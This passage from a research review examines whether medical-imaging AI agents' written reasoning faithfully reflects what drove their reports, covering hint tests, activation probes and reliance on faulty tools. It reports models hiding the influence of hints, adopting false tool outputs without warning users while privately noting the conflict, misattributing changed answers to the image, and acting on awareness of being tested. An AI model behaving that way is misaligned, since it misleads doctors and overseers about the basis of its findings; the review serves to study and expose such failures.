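The experiment covered four models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. It also can't show which individual answers changed because of the patient's sex. And a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact influenced its answer, which would be useless to a doctor.

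### Faithful reasoning and valid reasoning

Everything so far concerns whether reasoning reflects what the model relied on, which Nwadike and colleagues call "faithfulness". They call reasoning *valid* if each step is correct by the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion.

In the crashed run described earlier, the agent wrote "large" because of the classifier's output of 0.86. If the agent had stated this in its reasoning, the reasoning would have been faithful but invalid, and a doctor could have seen the mistake and corrected the report.

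Now suppose the segmentation program works, but the agent copies the finding of a small right effusion from last month's report, which is also in the prompt. It then writes "The program marked 120 millilitres on the right, so this is a small right effusion." The reasoning may be valid, and the doctor would find nothing wrong with it, but it isn't faithful. If the fluid had grown since last month, the agent might have written the same report.

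Validity is usually easier to check than faithfulness, which requires an experiment. To check validity, Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying the tool calls. Where that isn't possible, they accept a judge with a scoring guide but treat the result as weaker evidence.

Unsound reasoning does more damage in an agent than in a model that answers once, because the agent acts on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin et al., 2026) describes an agent that correctly identified the book series *Animorphs* after deciding, without checking, that a phrase reminded it of one of the books. Even when the answer is right, an unchecked guess can enter an agent's memory and steer its later searches. The paper defines "unfaithfulness" as the share of reasoning steps whose support from the available evidence falls below a threshold.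 Because this measures only support, an agent could score well on it while hiding what drove its answer.

The written reasoning can also visibly conflict with the answer, as when an agent writes that it doubts a tool's result and then includes that result in its report. A later section covers this failure.

### What the activations add

Some researchers study the model's activations instead of its text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input and predicts something about the run. For agents, an obvious thing to predict is whether the next step needs a tool, since a log has no entry for a call that the agent should have made but didn't.

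Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six models attempt tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model failed it. Then they trained a probe for each model on its activations just before it began to respond, using 900 tasks, and tested the probe on 2,250 others.

The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

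In practice, the models were much less selective about calling tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks that models can mostly solve without tools. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool prevented some unnecessary calls, but two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent in the smaller model and from 83.1 to 47.9 percent in the larger. Probes on the same two models still scored 0.93 and 0.94.

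The paper's title overstates this result. A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses, and the probe's score may partly reflect visible features of the task, such as how long the numbers are. The researchers also used the probe to choose the opening sentence of each response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. The signal is clearly useful to a developer, but the experiment intervened on the text, so it doesn't establish that the models' own decisions depend on it.

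Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested probes at each step of longer agent runs. They used a different label, counting a step as needing a tool if the reference solution called one there. The probes were right 75.3 percent of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 percent for Gemma 3 27B. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2 percent of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those failures. The probe flagged a similar share of all steps that needed a tool, which suggests that it was not just predicting what the agent was about to do. It also raised a false alarm on 23 percent of the steps that needed no tool, so a developer who paused the agent at every warning would interrupt many good runs.

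These probes read features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits activations into many components, few of them active at once, so that people can inspect and label them. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test set. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because an auditor can trace a warning to particular features. But some of the strongest features have labels like "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor would learn little about why the agent needed a tool.

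Removing the top ten features reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction on four of ten steps, which shows that the probe relied on them. The researchers didn't remove these features while the agent was choosing its action, so whether the agent also relied on them is unknown. The researchers also found that the warning thresholds would need adjusting for a new set of tools.

Activations can also carry information about why a model behaved as it did. Anthropic checks whether its models treat a situation as a test, since they may do so without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that internal readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Someone reading only the text could miss some of these cases. The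 post criticises the card for leaving unclear how common the awareness was and for barely estimating how it changed the model's behaviour. The figure is also an estimate that may contain errors, because one model investigated the readouts and another scored them.

Most people who read traces can't run any of these checks. A probe needs the model's activations, and Nwadike and colleagues point out that the developers of many leading models don't share them. A hospital that uses a model through an API would have to ask the provider to run the probe and report the result.

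## A direct comparison of an agent and a single-pass model on chest CT reports

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the planted-hint test on two systems that write chest CT reports, their agent RadAgent and the single-pass model CT-Chat. When a hint had changed a finding, RadAgent mentioned the hint 37.0 percent of the time and CT-Chat never did. The researchers describe this as a new capability that CT-Chat lacks entirely. But RadAgent has more tools than CT-Chat, a different language model and more room to write, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from working in recorded steps.

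### How RadAgent writes a report

RadAgent's central model is Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters that chooses the tool calls and writes the report. Its prompt contains only the scan's file path, not the scan itself, so all its information about the patient's lungs has to come from tools. This is an advantage over agents that keep the image in their input and can answer from it without using their tools.

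The agent has ten tools. Two are CT-Chat itself, which can draft a report or answer a question about the whole scan. Three are the classifier, effusion program and slice model that the invented example is based on. The other five outline organs, pick slices or adjust the contrast to suit lung, bone or soft tissue.

A run goes like this:

1. The agent asks CT-Chat for a draft report.
2. It works through a nine-item checklist, which covers the airways, lung tissue, pleura, heart, large vessels, upper abdomen, bones, chest wall and any devices such as catheters. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the checklist and a radiologist corrected it.
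3. At each turn, it writes out its current list of findings along with the next tool call.
4. When it has checked enough, it summarises the latest list in one paragraph and ignores all earlier messages.

The running list helps someone reading the trace find what may have prompted each change. If "pleural effusion" first appears on the list at turn six, the reader can check what the tool returned just before, although this doesn't prove that the tool output caused the change.

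Roschewitz and colleagues trained the central model by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. For the first 90 of 150 training steps, the reward was

*R*(quality) + 0.5 *R*(diversity) + 0.5 *R*(coherence) + 0.1 *R*(success)

and after that it was

*R*(quality) + 0.2 *R*(diversity) + 0.2 *R*(coherence) + 0.1 *R*(success) + 0.2 *R*(judge)

*R*(quality) measures how well the report agrees with the radiologist's. It is the sum of two F1 scores, one for the classifier's eighteen conditions and one for all abnormal findings. The second score gives half credit for the right condition in the wrong place. *R*(diversity) is the share of the ten tools that the agent used at least once. *R*(coherence) is the share of calls that either fed a later call or returned text the report could use, and *R*(success) is the share of calls that ran without an error.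 *R*(judge) is a language model's rating of how well the agent followed the checklist and how sensibly it ordered its calls. The researchers added it because the agent may otherwise start to ignore the checklist.

The reward has no term for writing a report that matches the tool outputs or for mentioning a hint. The quality term encourages the agent to use good outputs, but the agent could earn the full tool-use reward with calls that had no effect on the report.

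### Settling conflicts by majority

The system prompt warns the agent that tools make mistakes and tells it to double-check findings with several tools. If the tools disagree, the list of findings should follow the "majority agreement between the different tools". The final report must not contain contradictions, and it doesn't need to mention which tools the agent used.

A majority is good evidence only if the tools make different mistakes. Suppose CT-Chat's draft reports an effusion and CT-Chat confirms it when the agent asks, but the segmentation program marks no fluid. The majority is two to one for an effusion, although both votes for it came from the same model. The classifier isn't fully independent either, because it is a version of CT-CLIP, the model that CT-Chat uses to read scans. After training, RadAgent usually got the draft, ran the classifier once and then asked CT-Chat a series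 of questions, so most of its checking relied on the same model that wrote the draft.

In one of the published traces, the draft reported slight emphysema and tiny lung nodules. The classifier gave nodules a probability of 0.43, which it labelled "negative", and gave low probabilities to the other conditions, including emphysema and medical devices. CT-Chat later answered that devices were present. The final report listed emphysema, nodules and "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips". This contradicted the classifier on all three, and the phrase about devices repeats the checklist's wording instead of naming a device. The classifier may have been wrong, but in its final reasoning the agent gave no reason for disagreeing with it and wrote only that it had checked every item.

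In another trace, the agent worked around a failure. When asked about devices, CT-Chat responded by asking for the scan, so the agent extracted five slices and asked the slice model instead. That model described catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker lead, and all of them went into the report. From the report alone, a doctor can't tell these findings apart from ones that several tools confirmed. The trace shows that they came from five slices, spaced about fifty apart, so a doctor who reads it may decide to check them.

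### Report accuracy

Roschewitz and colleagues measured accuracy by running a text classifier over each generated report to find which of the eighteen conditions it mentioned, then comparing the result with labels from the radiologist's report. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the eighteen conditions equally, so rare conditions count as much as common ones, while micro-F1 pools all the decisions. RadAgent beat CT-Chat by 5.8 points on macro-F1 and 5.1 points on micro-F1, though the project's web page lists 6.0 and 5.4. The relative gains they report imply that, out of 100, CT-Chat scored about 16 on macro-F1 and 27 on micro-F1, while RadAgent scored about 22 and 32 or 33.

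These are real improvements, but the agent still misses or invents many findings. The scores also don't measure whether a report gets the side or size of a finding right. If the patient in the effusion example had a small right effusion and the report described a large left one, the report would still get full credit for pleural effusion.

The researchers had a good reason to avoid GREEN, a common alternative in which a language model compares two reports. In their example, the patient had large effusions on both sides. GREEN gave a score of 0.88 to a long report that denied any effusion, because it matched many normal findings, and 0.22 to a short report that described the effusions correctly.

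RadAgent's training reward includes the score for the eighteen conditions, which the researchers later used to compare the agent with CT-Chat. Training on this measure could account for some of the gain.

### The hint experiment

The hint test used 1,000 scans. Each hint began "Hint: I think that" and made a correct or incorrect suggestion about one condition chosen at random from the patient's real report.

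Write *t* for the true label of the condition (present or absent), *y*₀ for the system's finding without a hint, *y*ₕ for its finding with the hint, and *h* for the label the hint suggests. *Robustness* uses only the incorrect hints:

robustness = P(*y*ₕ = *t* | *y*₀ = *t*)

This is the share of initially correct findings that stay correct after a misleading hint. RadAgent scored 83.7 percent and CT-Chat 58.9 percent.

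The second measure, which they call faithfulness, is the acknowledgement rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues used:

acknowledgement = P(*A* = 1 | *y*ₕ ≠ *y*₀ and *y*ₕ = *h*)

*A* is 1 if the trace or report explicitly mentions the hint's influence. In cases where a hint changed the finding, RadAgent's output met this criterion 37.0 percent of the time and CT-Chat's 0.0 percent.

The two measures are more informative together. If 100 correct findings each came with a misleading hint, CT-Chat would get about 41 wrong and mention none of the hints. RadAgent would get about 16 wrong. If it acknowledges misleading hints as often as hints in general, it would mention the hint in about six of those errors and leave it out in the other ten. RadAgent would therefore reduce the hidden errors from about 41 to about ten, and roughly four fifths of that reduction would come from following fewer hints.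 This reduction matters more for patients than the acknowledgement score.

RadAgent's design probably explains some of its robustness. CT-Chat processes the hint and the scan together. In RadAgent, the hint goes to the central model, while the classifier and the segmentation programs receive only the scan, so the hint can't affect their output. The tools that take text won't receive the hint either, unless the agent copies it into its questions. A log of the tool inputs would show whether the agent did this.

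### What 37 percent against zero can show

CT-Chat had almost nowhere to mention a hint, because it outputs a radiology report, which doesn't normally discuss how someone phrased the request. RadAgent writes reasoning at every turn, and a mention anywhere in that reasoning could count. The difference between 37 and zero may therefore come mostly from RadAgent's extra space to write, which a reasoning model without tools would also have.

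The 37 percent figure is uncertain. The researchers used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to label which traces acknowledged the hint. To check its labels, they had GPT-5.4-mini relabel up to 100 cases of each kind, but found only 61 acknowledged cases to relabel. If there were no others, the figure is 61 out of about 165, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 30 and 44 percent from chance alone.

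The two models agreed on 91 percent of the RadAgent cases they both labelled and disagreed on about 15. Labelling errors can raise or lower an acknowledgement score, though Roschewitz and colleagues cautiously treat their scores as upper bounds because the labels are imperfect. The rate would be about 28 percent if the first model had wrongly counted all 15 cases as acknowledgements, and about 46 percent if it had missed 15 real ones.

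Random changes could also lower it. RadAgent runs at temperature 1.0, so its findings may differ between two runs with the same prompt. Because each condition is either present or absent, any change after an opposing hint matches the hint, even one that would have happened without it. The agent couldn't truthfully attribute that kind of change to the hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to give more faithful reasoning, describes a stricter test. It uses only incorrect hints and questions that the model first answers correctly, and the questions are open-ended so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. Open-ended questions would be awkward for a fixed list of conditions, but the researchers could have run RadAgent twice without a hint to estimate how often its findings change by chance.

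The test also accepts weak acknowledgements of the hint. The instructions to the labelling model allow "You mentioned bronchiectasis, and that matches the scan." The test only counts cases where the finding changed after the hint, but a doctor who read this sentence would think that the agent had found bronchiectasis (widened airways) on the scan and that the user's remark happened to agree.

More importantly, acknowledging a hint doesn't show that the tool outputs support the finding. Suppose all three tools in the effusion example find no fluid, but a hint suggests that there is some. If the agent writes "As you suggested, there is a pleural effusion", this counts in full towards its acknowledgement score, even though every tool output contradicts the finding. An agent that ignored every hint and based each finding on good evidence would have no score, because there would be no changes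 to acknowledge.

### MedScribe and the value of the loop

*MedScribe* (Orlando, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison. Its agent uses Llama 3.1-8B to match the language model inside CT-Chat. The agent's tools outline organs, effusions and other structures, then measure their volume, density and position. For each condition, the system finds the three training scans with the most similar measurements and shows the agent the text about that condition from their reports.

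MedScribe scored 0.32 on macro-F1 when it started from a standard template with no information about the patient, and 0.24 when it started from CT-Chat's draft, as RadAgent does. CT-Chat alone scored 0.09 in the same experiment. The draft evidently contained errors that MedScribe didn't correct, and RadAgent may have the same problem.

The researchers also tested the system without the loop, giving the language model the request and all the tool results at once. This version scored 0.26, so about 17 of the 23 points that MedScribe gained over CT-Chat didn't depend on choosing tools step by step. A simple program that took a majority vote and filled in fixed sentences scored 0.27, though its reports read badly. The version without the loop was better than the agent at naming the side of an effusion (the "right" in the effusion example), with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.59. The loop still produced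 the best overall reports, but most of the accuracy came from the tools and the retrieved examples.

Orlando and colleagues also argue that MedScribe's errors are easy to trace. They selected 259 scans on which the program's lung outlines were unusually large, and so probably wrong. Macro-F1 fell from 0.323 on all scans to 0.234 on these. For the ten lung conditions alone, it fell from 0.312 to 0.230. They take this as evidence that the error spreads only through the affected region.

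The numbers don't support that. They imply that the score for the other eight conditions, such as an enlarged heart or calcified arteries, fell by almost 0.10, slightly more than the score for the lung conditions. A bad lung outline should have affected those eight less. These patients may have been harder to report on. Showing that the outline was at fault would require correcting it on the same scans and rerunning the agent.

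MedScribe has no rule for resolving conflicts between a draft and a tool, or among the three retrieved reports. The language model weighs the conflicting sources but outputs no explanation of how it does so. Orlando and colleagues suggest showing how many of the three reports agree, which would give the reader a rough measure of confidence.

### Separating perception from writing

*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among three components. A perception model, Rad-VL-JEPA, retrieves the report of another patient with a similar scan to use as a draft. A small language model (1.7 billion parameters) then sends the perception model up to 24 questions about the current scan, half about whether a condition is present and half about details such as location. Finally, a separate language model, Claude Opus 5.5,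 edits the draft.

The reward for the question-asking model is more closely tied to evidence than RadAgent's. For a question about whether a condition is present, with a weight *w* that is larger for rare conditions, the model receives:

- *w* if the draft was wrong and the perception model's answer is right
- 0.3*w* if both were wrong
- −*w* if the draft was right and the answer is wrong
- 0 otherwise

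A call therefore earns nothing just for adding variety. It has to target an error in the draft.

The full system scored 0.596 on micro-F1 and 0.535 on macro-F1. The best single-pass model scored 0.377 and 0.331, and CT-Chat scored 0.294 and 0.174. The researchers estimated RadAgent's scores as 0.325 and 0.222 from its published results.

The unedited draft, a report about a different patient, already scored 0.534 in micro-F1 and 0.439 in macro-F1, higher than RadAgent or any single-pass model in that comparison. Good retrieval gave the system most of its lead, and the questions and edits added 6.2 points of micro-F1 and 9.6 points of macro-F1.

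Because the components are separate, the researchers could measure what each one contributed. Copying the perception model's answers directly into the list of findings gave a macro-F1 of 0.548, so the editor lost about 1.3 points when it turned them into prose. The researchers could also score the perception model on each condition. When it reported a pleural effusion, it was right 84 percent of the time, but for a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) it was right only 30 percent. A doctor could use figures like these to decide which findings to check first.

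The editor can only replace a numbered sentence or insert one after it, and it must cite the answers that support each edit. This gives a much clearer record than a paragraph that summarises a list. But sentences that the editor leaves alone have no citation, and they describe someone else's scan. In one published case, a sentence in the draft mentioned a 3.9 mm nodule on the right and a 4.3 mm nodule on the left, and both measurements stayed in the final report. The radiologist's report for the actual patient described nodules of about 7 by 3 mm and 5 by 4.5 mm, in different parts of the lungs. When the editor changed that sentence, it correctly added a nodule in the right lower lobe but gave the wrong size.

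A system like this should use the information already in its log to mark every sentence that it copied from another patient's report and didn't check.

### The same baseline with four different scores

Some of the best results on these scans come from a model with no tools. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, trained a single model to write out its reasoning about a CT scan before the report, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for listing the right abnormalities. Its reports had a macro-F1 of 0.592. *NV-Reason-CT* states that the written reasoning should not be assumed to reveal the model's internal computation, and presents it as an explanation for doctors to review alongside the scan.

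The table gives macro-F1 scores from the four papers for the eighteen conditions, all measured on the public validation scans of the CT-RATE dataset.

| Paper | CT-Chat | New system | New system uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roschewitz and colleagues | about 0.16 | about 0.22 | yes |
| Orlando and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.32 | yes |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 0.174 | 0.535 | yes |
| Myronenko and colleagues | 0.184 | 0.592 | no |

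CT-Chat's score ranges from 0.09 to 0.184 across papers, a wider gap than RadAgent's improvement over it. The papers used different prompts and different subsets of the scans, and Myronenko and colleagues took their CT-Chat figure from earlier work. Small differences between systems in different papers therefore mean very little. Large differences probably reflect better systems, but those systems also had different training data and different models for reading the scan.

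Myronenko and colleagues also tested the version of CT-CLIP that RadAgent uses as its classifier. It scored 0.266 when they counted any probability above 0.5 as a positive finding. RadAgent's modest accuracy may therefore come more from weak tools than from the agent design, and the same design might do much better with a better classifier. Given the results in the table, RadAgent's gain over CT-Chat can't be used as evidence that agents are more accurate than single models, though the table doesn't show that they are less accurate either.

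### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out what the recorded steps contribute, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Two studies outside CT reporting nearly do this. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) tests models on surgical scenes with and without tools, using the same model, task instruction and request for brief reasoning, plus a neutral note that tools are available. With tools, InternVL2.5-8B scored 14 points higher at recognising the surgeon's actions but 1.7 points lower at judging the surgeon's skill. Comparing two different systems would not have shown how much the effect of tools varies by task.

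*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) addresses transparency more directly. It tests six language models on patient charts with some facts changed, and scores how well the answers respond to the changes. Each model answered both in a single pass and with a tool that returned one section of the chart at a time. Five of the six responded better with the tool, by between 2.5 and 20.3 points. GPT-5.4 didn't improve, though it looked up the same sections as the others. The best model scored only 27.3 percent. Tool use can therefore make the same model's answers depend more on the evidence, but a log of the right lookups doesn't guarantee that they do.

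For CT reports, a fair experiment would need at least four versions of one system.

| Version | Writes reasoning | Gets tool outputs | Chooses its own calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | no | no | no |
| Reasoning | yes | no | no |
| Outputs supplied | yes | yes, all at once | no |
| Agent | yes | yes | yes |

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of having room to write, including how much of the 37 percent it explains. The third version would add information from the tools, and the fourth would add the freedom to choose steps. All four should use the same language model, training scans and reward for report quality. They should also use similar amounts of computation, since RadAgent runs on eight GPUs.

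The first two versions need a language model that can read the scan directly, which RadAgent's central model can't do. Giving the agent such a model would make the comparison fair, but it would also let the agent bypass its tools, so the researchers should run the agent both with and without direct access to the scan. If the reports were equally good either way, hiding the scan from the model would be the better design, because everything in the report about the scan would have to pass through the log.

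In the hint test, each version should get the same hints, and the log should show whether a hint reached the tools. The researchers should rerun every version without hints to measure how often findings change by chance, and report results for correct and incorrect hints separately. They should also count unacknowledged errors as a share of all scans, because the acknowledgement rate covers only the cases where a system followed the hint. A robust system follows hints in fewer cases than a weak one, and perhaps in quite different ones.

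Such a study would have to be larger than the RadAgent experiment. Distinguishing a 37 percent acknowledgement rate from a 47 percent one would require roughly 380 hint-driven changes per system. RadAgent produced about 165 from 1,000 scans, so at the same rate the study would need around 2,300 scans. Radiologists would also have to judge whether the tool outputs support a sample of the findings, because testing with hints doesn't measure that.

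## What happens when a tool returns a wrong result

Suppose the program that loads the scan in the effusion example swaps left and right. The patient has a little fluid on the left, and the classifier correctly detects it with a probability of 0.86. But the segmentation program receives the mirrored scan and marks 120 millilitres on the right. The agent picks a slice from the same mirrored scan, and the image model describes "a small amount of fluid on the right". The agent reports a "small right pleural effusion".

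A doctor who compares this report with the trace will find nothing wrong. Everything in the report comes from tool outputs, which the harness recorded accurately. The agent relied on those outputs, and would have written "left" if the tools had returned "left". The hash chain is intact. Rerunning the segmentation program on the same mirrored scan again gives 120 millilitres on the right. The report passes every test from the first section except correctness.

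*RadAgents* (2025), a paper about a different chest X-ray system from RadAgent, includes a trace with a similar error. A user asked whether the patient's windpipe was in the midline. The tool outlined the windpipe, returned the status "SUCCESS" and classified its position as "midline", but the windpipe was displaced to the right.

### Errors with and without a message

Agents usually react when a tool reports a failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six language models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and put one fault into most runs. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others silently altered a returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent of trials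 with a plausible wrong value.

The agents also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call worked normally. If they raised unrelated complaints equally often in the corrupted trials, they noticed only about 44 percent of the wrong values. A language model judged whether the agents noticed an error by reading what they wrote next, so an agent that noticed the error but didn't mention it counts as a miss.

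The agents detected the three kinds of explicit error at rates within a point of each other, even though the errors call for different responses. This suggests that the agents were mostly reacting to the error message. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 points on average.

The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the files, bookings and accounts the agents managed. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads can still change what the agent reports. This is the main danger for an agent that only produces a report.

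### How often false results reach the answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and corrupted what the tools returned. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In document summaries that a second language model wrote for the agent, they replaced one of the main claims with a false one. The third tool ran code for arithmetic problems, and the researchers scaled its outputs up or down by a factor of up to two and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

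The *adoption rate* is the share of runs with a false tool result in which the agent's answer used the false content. The *override rate* is the adoption rate for questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Mean adoption rate (%) | Mean override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Document summaries | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |

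The override rate is better evidence of a problem, because search tools are meant to supply facts the model doesn't know. Without searching, the models got only 54.7 percent of the search questions right on average. Six of them averaged 94.2 percent with correct search results, so trusting the search engine usually makes sense.

Trusting a wrong sum is harder to defend, because the four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the arithmetic problems on their own, yet adopted the tool's false output on 49 to 60 percent of the problems they could solve. When search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6 percent of the time.

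Stronger models had the same weakness. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false answers. Their override rates were between 33 and 40 percent.

In arithmetic, six models adopted false outputs 40.2 percent of the time when a tool returned them, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the user supplied the same outputs. The rate barely changed for search results and summaries. The two set-ups also differed in whether the agent had a tool to call, so the source may not be the only reason for the drop.

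### Doubts that never reach the user

In many of these runs, the agent had detected a problem. The text generated by two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent, respectively, of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted a false tool output. The models wrote the correct value in 73 and 64 percent of those runs, then gave the wrong one as their answer. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2 percent of the answers with false content included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from one model.

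This is a good argument for keeping the reasoning. If a radiology agent behaved in the same way, its report would state the finding confidently, and a doctor would have to read the trace to see that the agent had doubted it. But some models rarely express such doubts. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict in only 4.1 percent of the arithmetic runs where it adopted a false output, although the researchers had only a summary of it.

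Yang and colleagues tried several remedies, and none came close to solving the problem. Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls gave the best balance. In six models, this cut adoption of wrong results from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for arithmetic, from 39.0 to 35.2 percent for summaries, and from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search. It didn't reduce accuracy when the tools were right.

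Telling agents to compare results with their existing knowledge worked better for search and summaries, where adoption of wrong results fell to 67.6 and 29.3 percent, respectively. However, when the results were correct, accuracy fell by about three points for search and four for summaries, probably because the agents also relied less on good results.

Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3 percent. Further training reduced adoption by at most 4.7 points. Directly shifting the models' activations also reduced adoption, but rarely made the answers much more accurate.

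Kraishan also instructed two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but this made no measurable difference. An instruction to check may work better if it tells the agent to do something specific, such as making another call.

### Copying a trained model

An agent often has no good way to redo a prediction from a specialised network, as it could with a sum. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models access to a graph neural network, which classifies items using their content and their links to other items. The task was to sort research papers into 40 subject areas using the citations between papers.

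The largest agent, with 7 billion parameters, gave the same answer as the network 97.6 to 99.2 percent of the time, depending on the group of papers. It gave the same answer as it had without tools only 17 to 37 percent of the time. The more capable models deferred more to the network, with agreement rising from about 60 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 98 percent for the largest.

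To estimate how much this deference hurt performance, the researchers imagined an oracle that knows the right answer. For each paper, the oracle picks the best answer from the agent with the network, the agent with a tool that looks up the subjects of linked papers, and the agent with no tools.

oracle gap = accuracy of the oracle − accuracy of the agent with the network

The gap was 0.12 for papers whose links mostly led to other subjects, 0.18 for mixed cases and 0.22 for papers whose links mostly stayed within their own subject. In the last group, the agent with the lookup tool was right 81 percent of the time and the network 71 percent.

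These gaps overstate what better judgement would have gained. The agent with the network didn't have the lookup tool in the same run, and the oracle counts as correct whenever one of the three answers is right by luck. Copying the network was also better than guessing, since the agent without tools was right 16 to 42 percent of the time and the network was right 30 to 71 percent.

More worryingly, the agent did little to find out whether the network was reliable. The tool offered a separate score meant to flag likely mistakes, but in 83 percent of cases the agent made a single call and accepted the label.

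However, it is difficult to know when to distrust the network. One simple rule switched to the lookup tool when most of a paper's neighbours shared a subject. This raised accuracy from 71 to 83 percent in the last group but lowered it in the other two, so there was no overall gain. The researchers estimate that even the best rule based on the available uncertainty measures would recover at most about a third of the gap.

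The trace of an agent like this shows where the answer came from. But if the network's output is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, because the agent does not check that output.

### A false finding in radiology

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small pilot closer to the effusion example. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions from radiology images alone, then answered again after an analysis tool gave them a false finding.

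When the tool returned a false finding, Haiku 4.5 abandoned 15 of its 18 correct answers, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 6 of 14, Sonnet 5 abandoned 3 of 15 and Opus 5 abandoned 1 of 13. Sonnet 5's result looks better than it should because the model never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases. Opus 5 usually gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong, so it may have been ignoring the tool, as the next section discusses. When the false finding was instead given in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, all four models abandoned at least three quarters of their correct answers.

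The models rarely disclosed these changes in their explanations. Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal dome shape, but after reading the false claim attributed to a radiologist, it described the same image as showing a loss of that shape. Another model labelled almost none of the explanations as mentioning a conflict, and most as citing the image as the basis for the new answer.

A doctor who saw only the second explanation would take it for an independent reading of the scan. Developers could make the change visible by having the agent record its own reading before it sees the tool's result. Unlike RadAgent, such an agent would need to read the scan itself.

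### Using the log to find the faulty tool

Once someone knows a report is wrong, a trace can help them find out why. *EviAgent* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an agent that writes chest X-ray reports. The agent reported an opacity in the left lung, consistent with pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue). The radiologist had described opacities at the base of both lungs and mild congestion of the blood vessels.

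According to the log, the tool that locates findings had marked the opacity only on the left, and the classifier had returned "edema". The researchers conclude that these two tools caused the errors and the language model passed them on unchanged. A developer would therefore know to work on the tools before rewriting the agent's prompt. With a single-pass model, the developer would have only the X-ray and the wrong report.

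This conclusion is plausible, but the log doesn't fully establish it. The language model also receives the X-ray at the start, so it might have reported edema without the classifier. To find out, someone would have to rerun the agent without the classifier's output.

The report contains another apparent error that the researchers don't discuss. It mentions an endotracheal tube, which usually goes in through the mouth, but the radiologist described a tracheostomy tube, which goes in through the neck. The classifier had returned only "support devices", so the error probably came from the language model or from the old reports it had retrieved. The tools that examined the image may therefore not be responsible for every mistake.

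A log can also lead a developer to blame the wrong component. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, warns that a silent failure can come from anywhere between the agent and the tool, including the software that connects them. In the mirrored scan, the log shows that the segmentation program returned the wrong side, but the program worked correctly and the loading software caused the error. A developer might never find the cause if the harness doesn't log loading as a separate step.

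Traces of longer runs often contain enough evidence to catch an error before the run ends. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the traces of runs already known to have failed, and the same evidence would probably be harder to spot in a live run that might be fine.

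### Someone has to be able to check the tool

Locating a fault this way requires evidence from a source other than the suspect tool. Qi and colleagues had a radiologist's report for comparison, and they caution that a traceable finding can still be wrong. Without that report, a reader of the same log would have had little reason to question "edema".

In the mirrored case, a doctor who opened the scan as the tools received it would probably notice that the heart was on the wrong side. The doctor would have no such clue from a trace that contained only a volume, a side and a sentence. This is a good reason to store the images each tool received and make them easy to open from the report.

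A second model can sometimes catch a tool's error. The windpipe error in *RadAgents* was found because another model examined the image itself, instead of relying on the tool's label, and got a different result. The system then retrieved three similar cases and corrected its answer. This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the check works.

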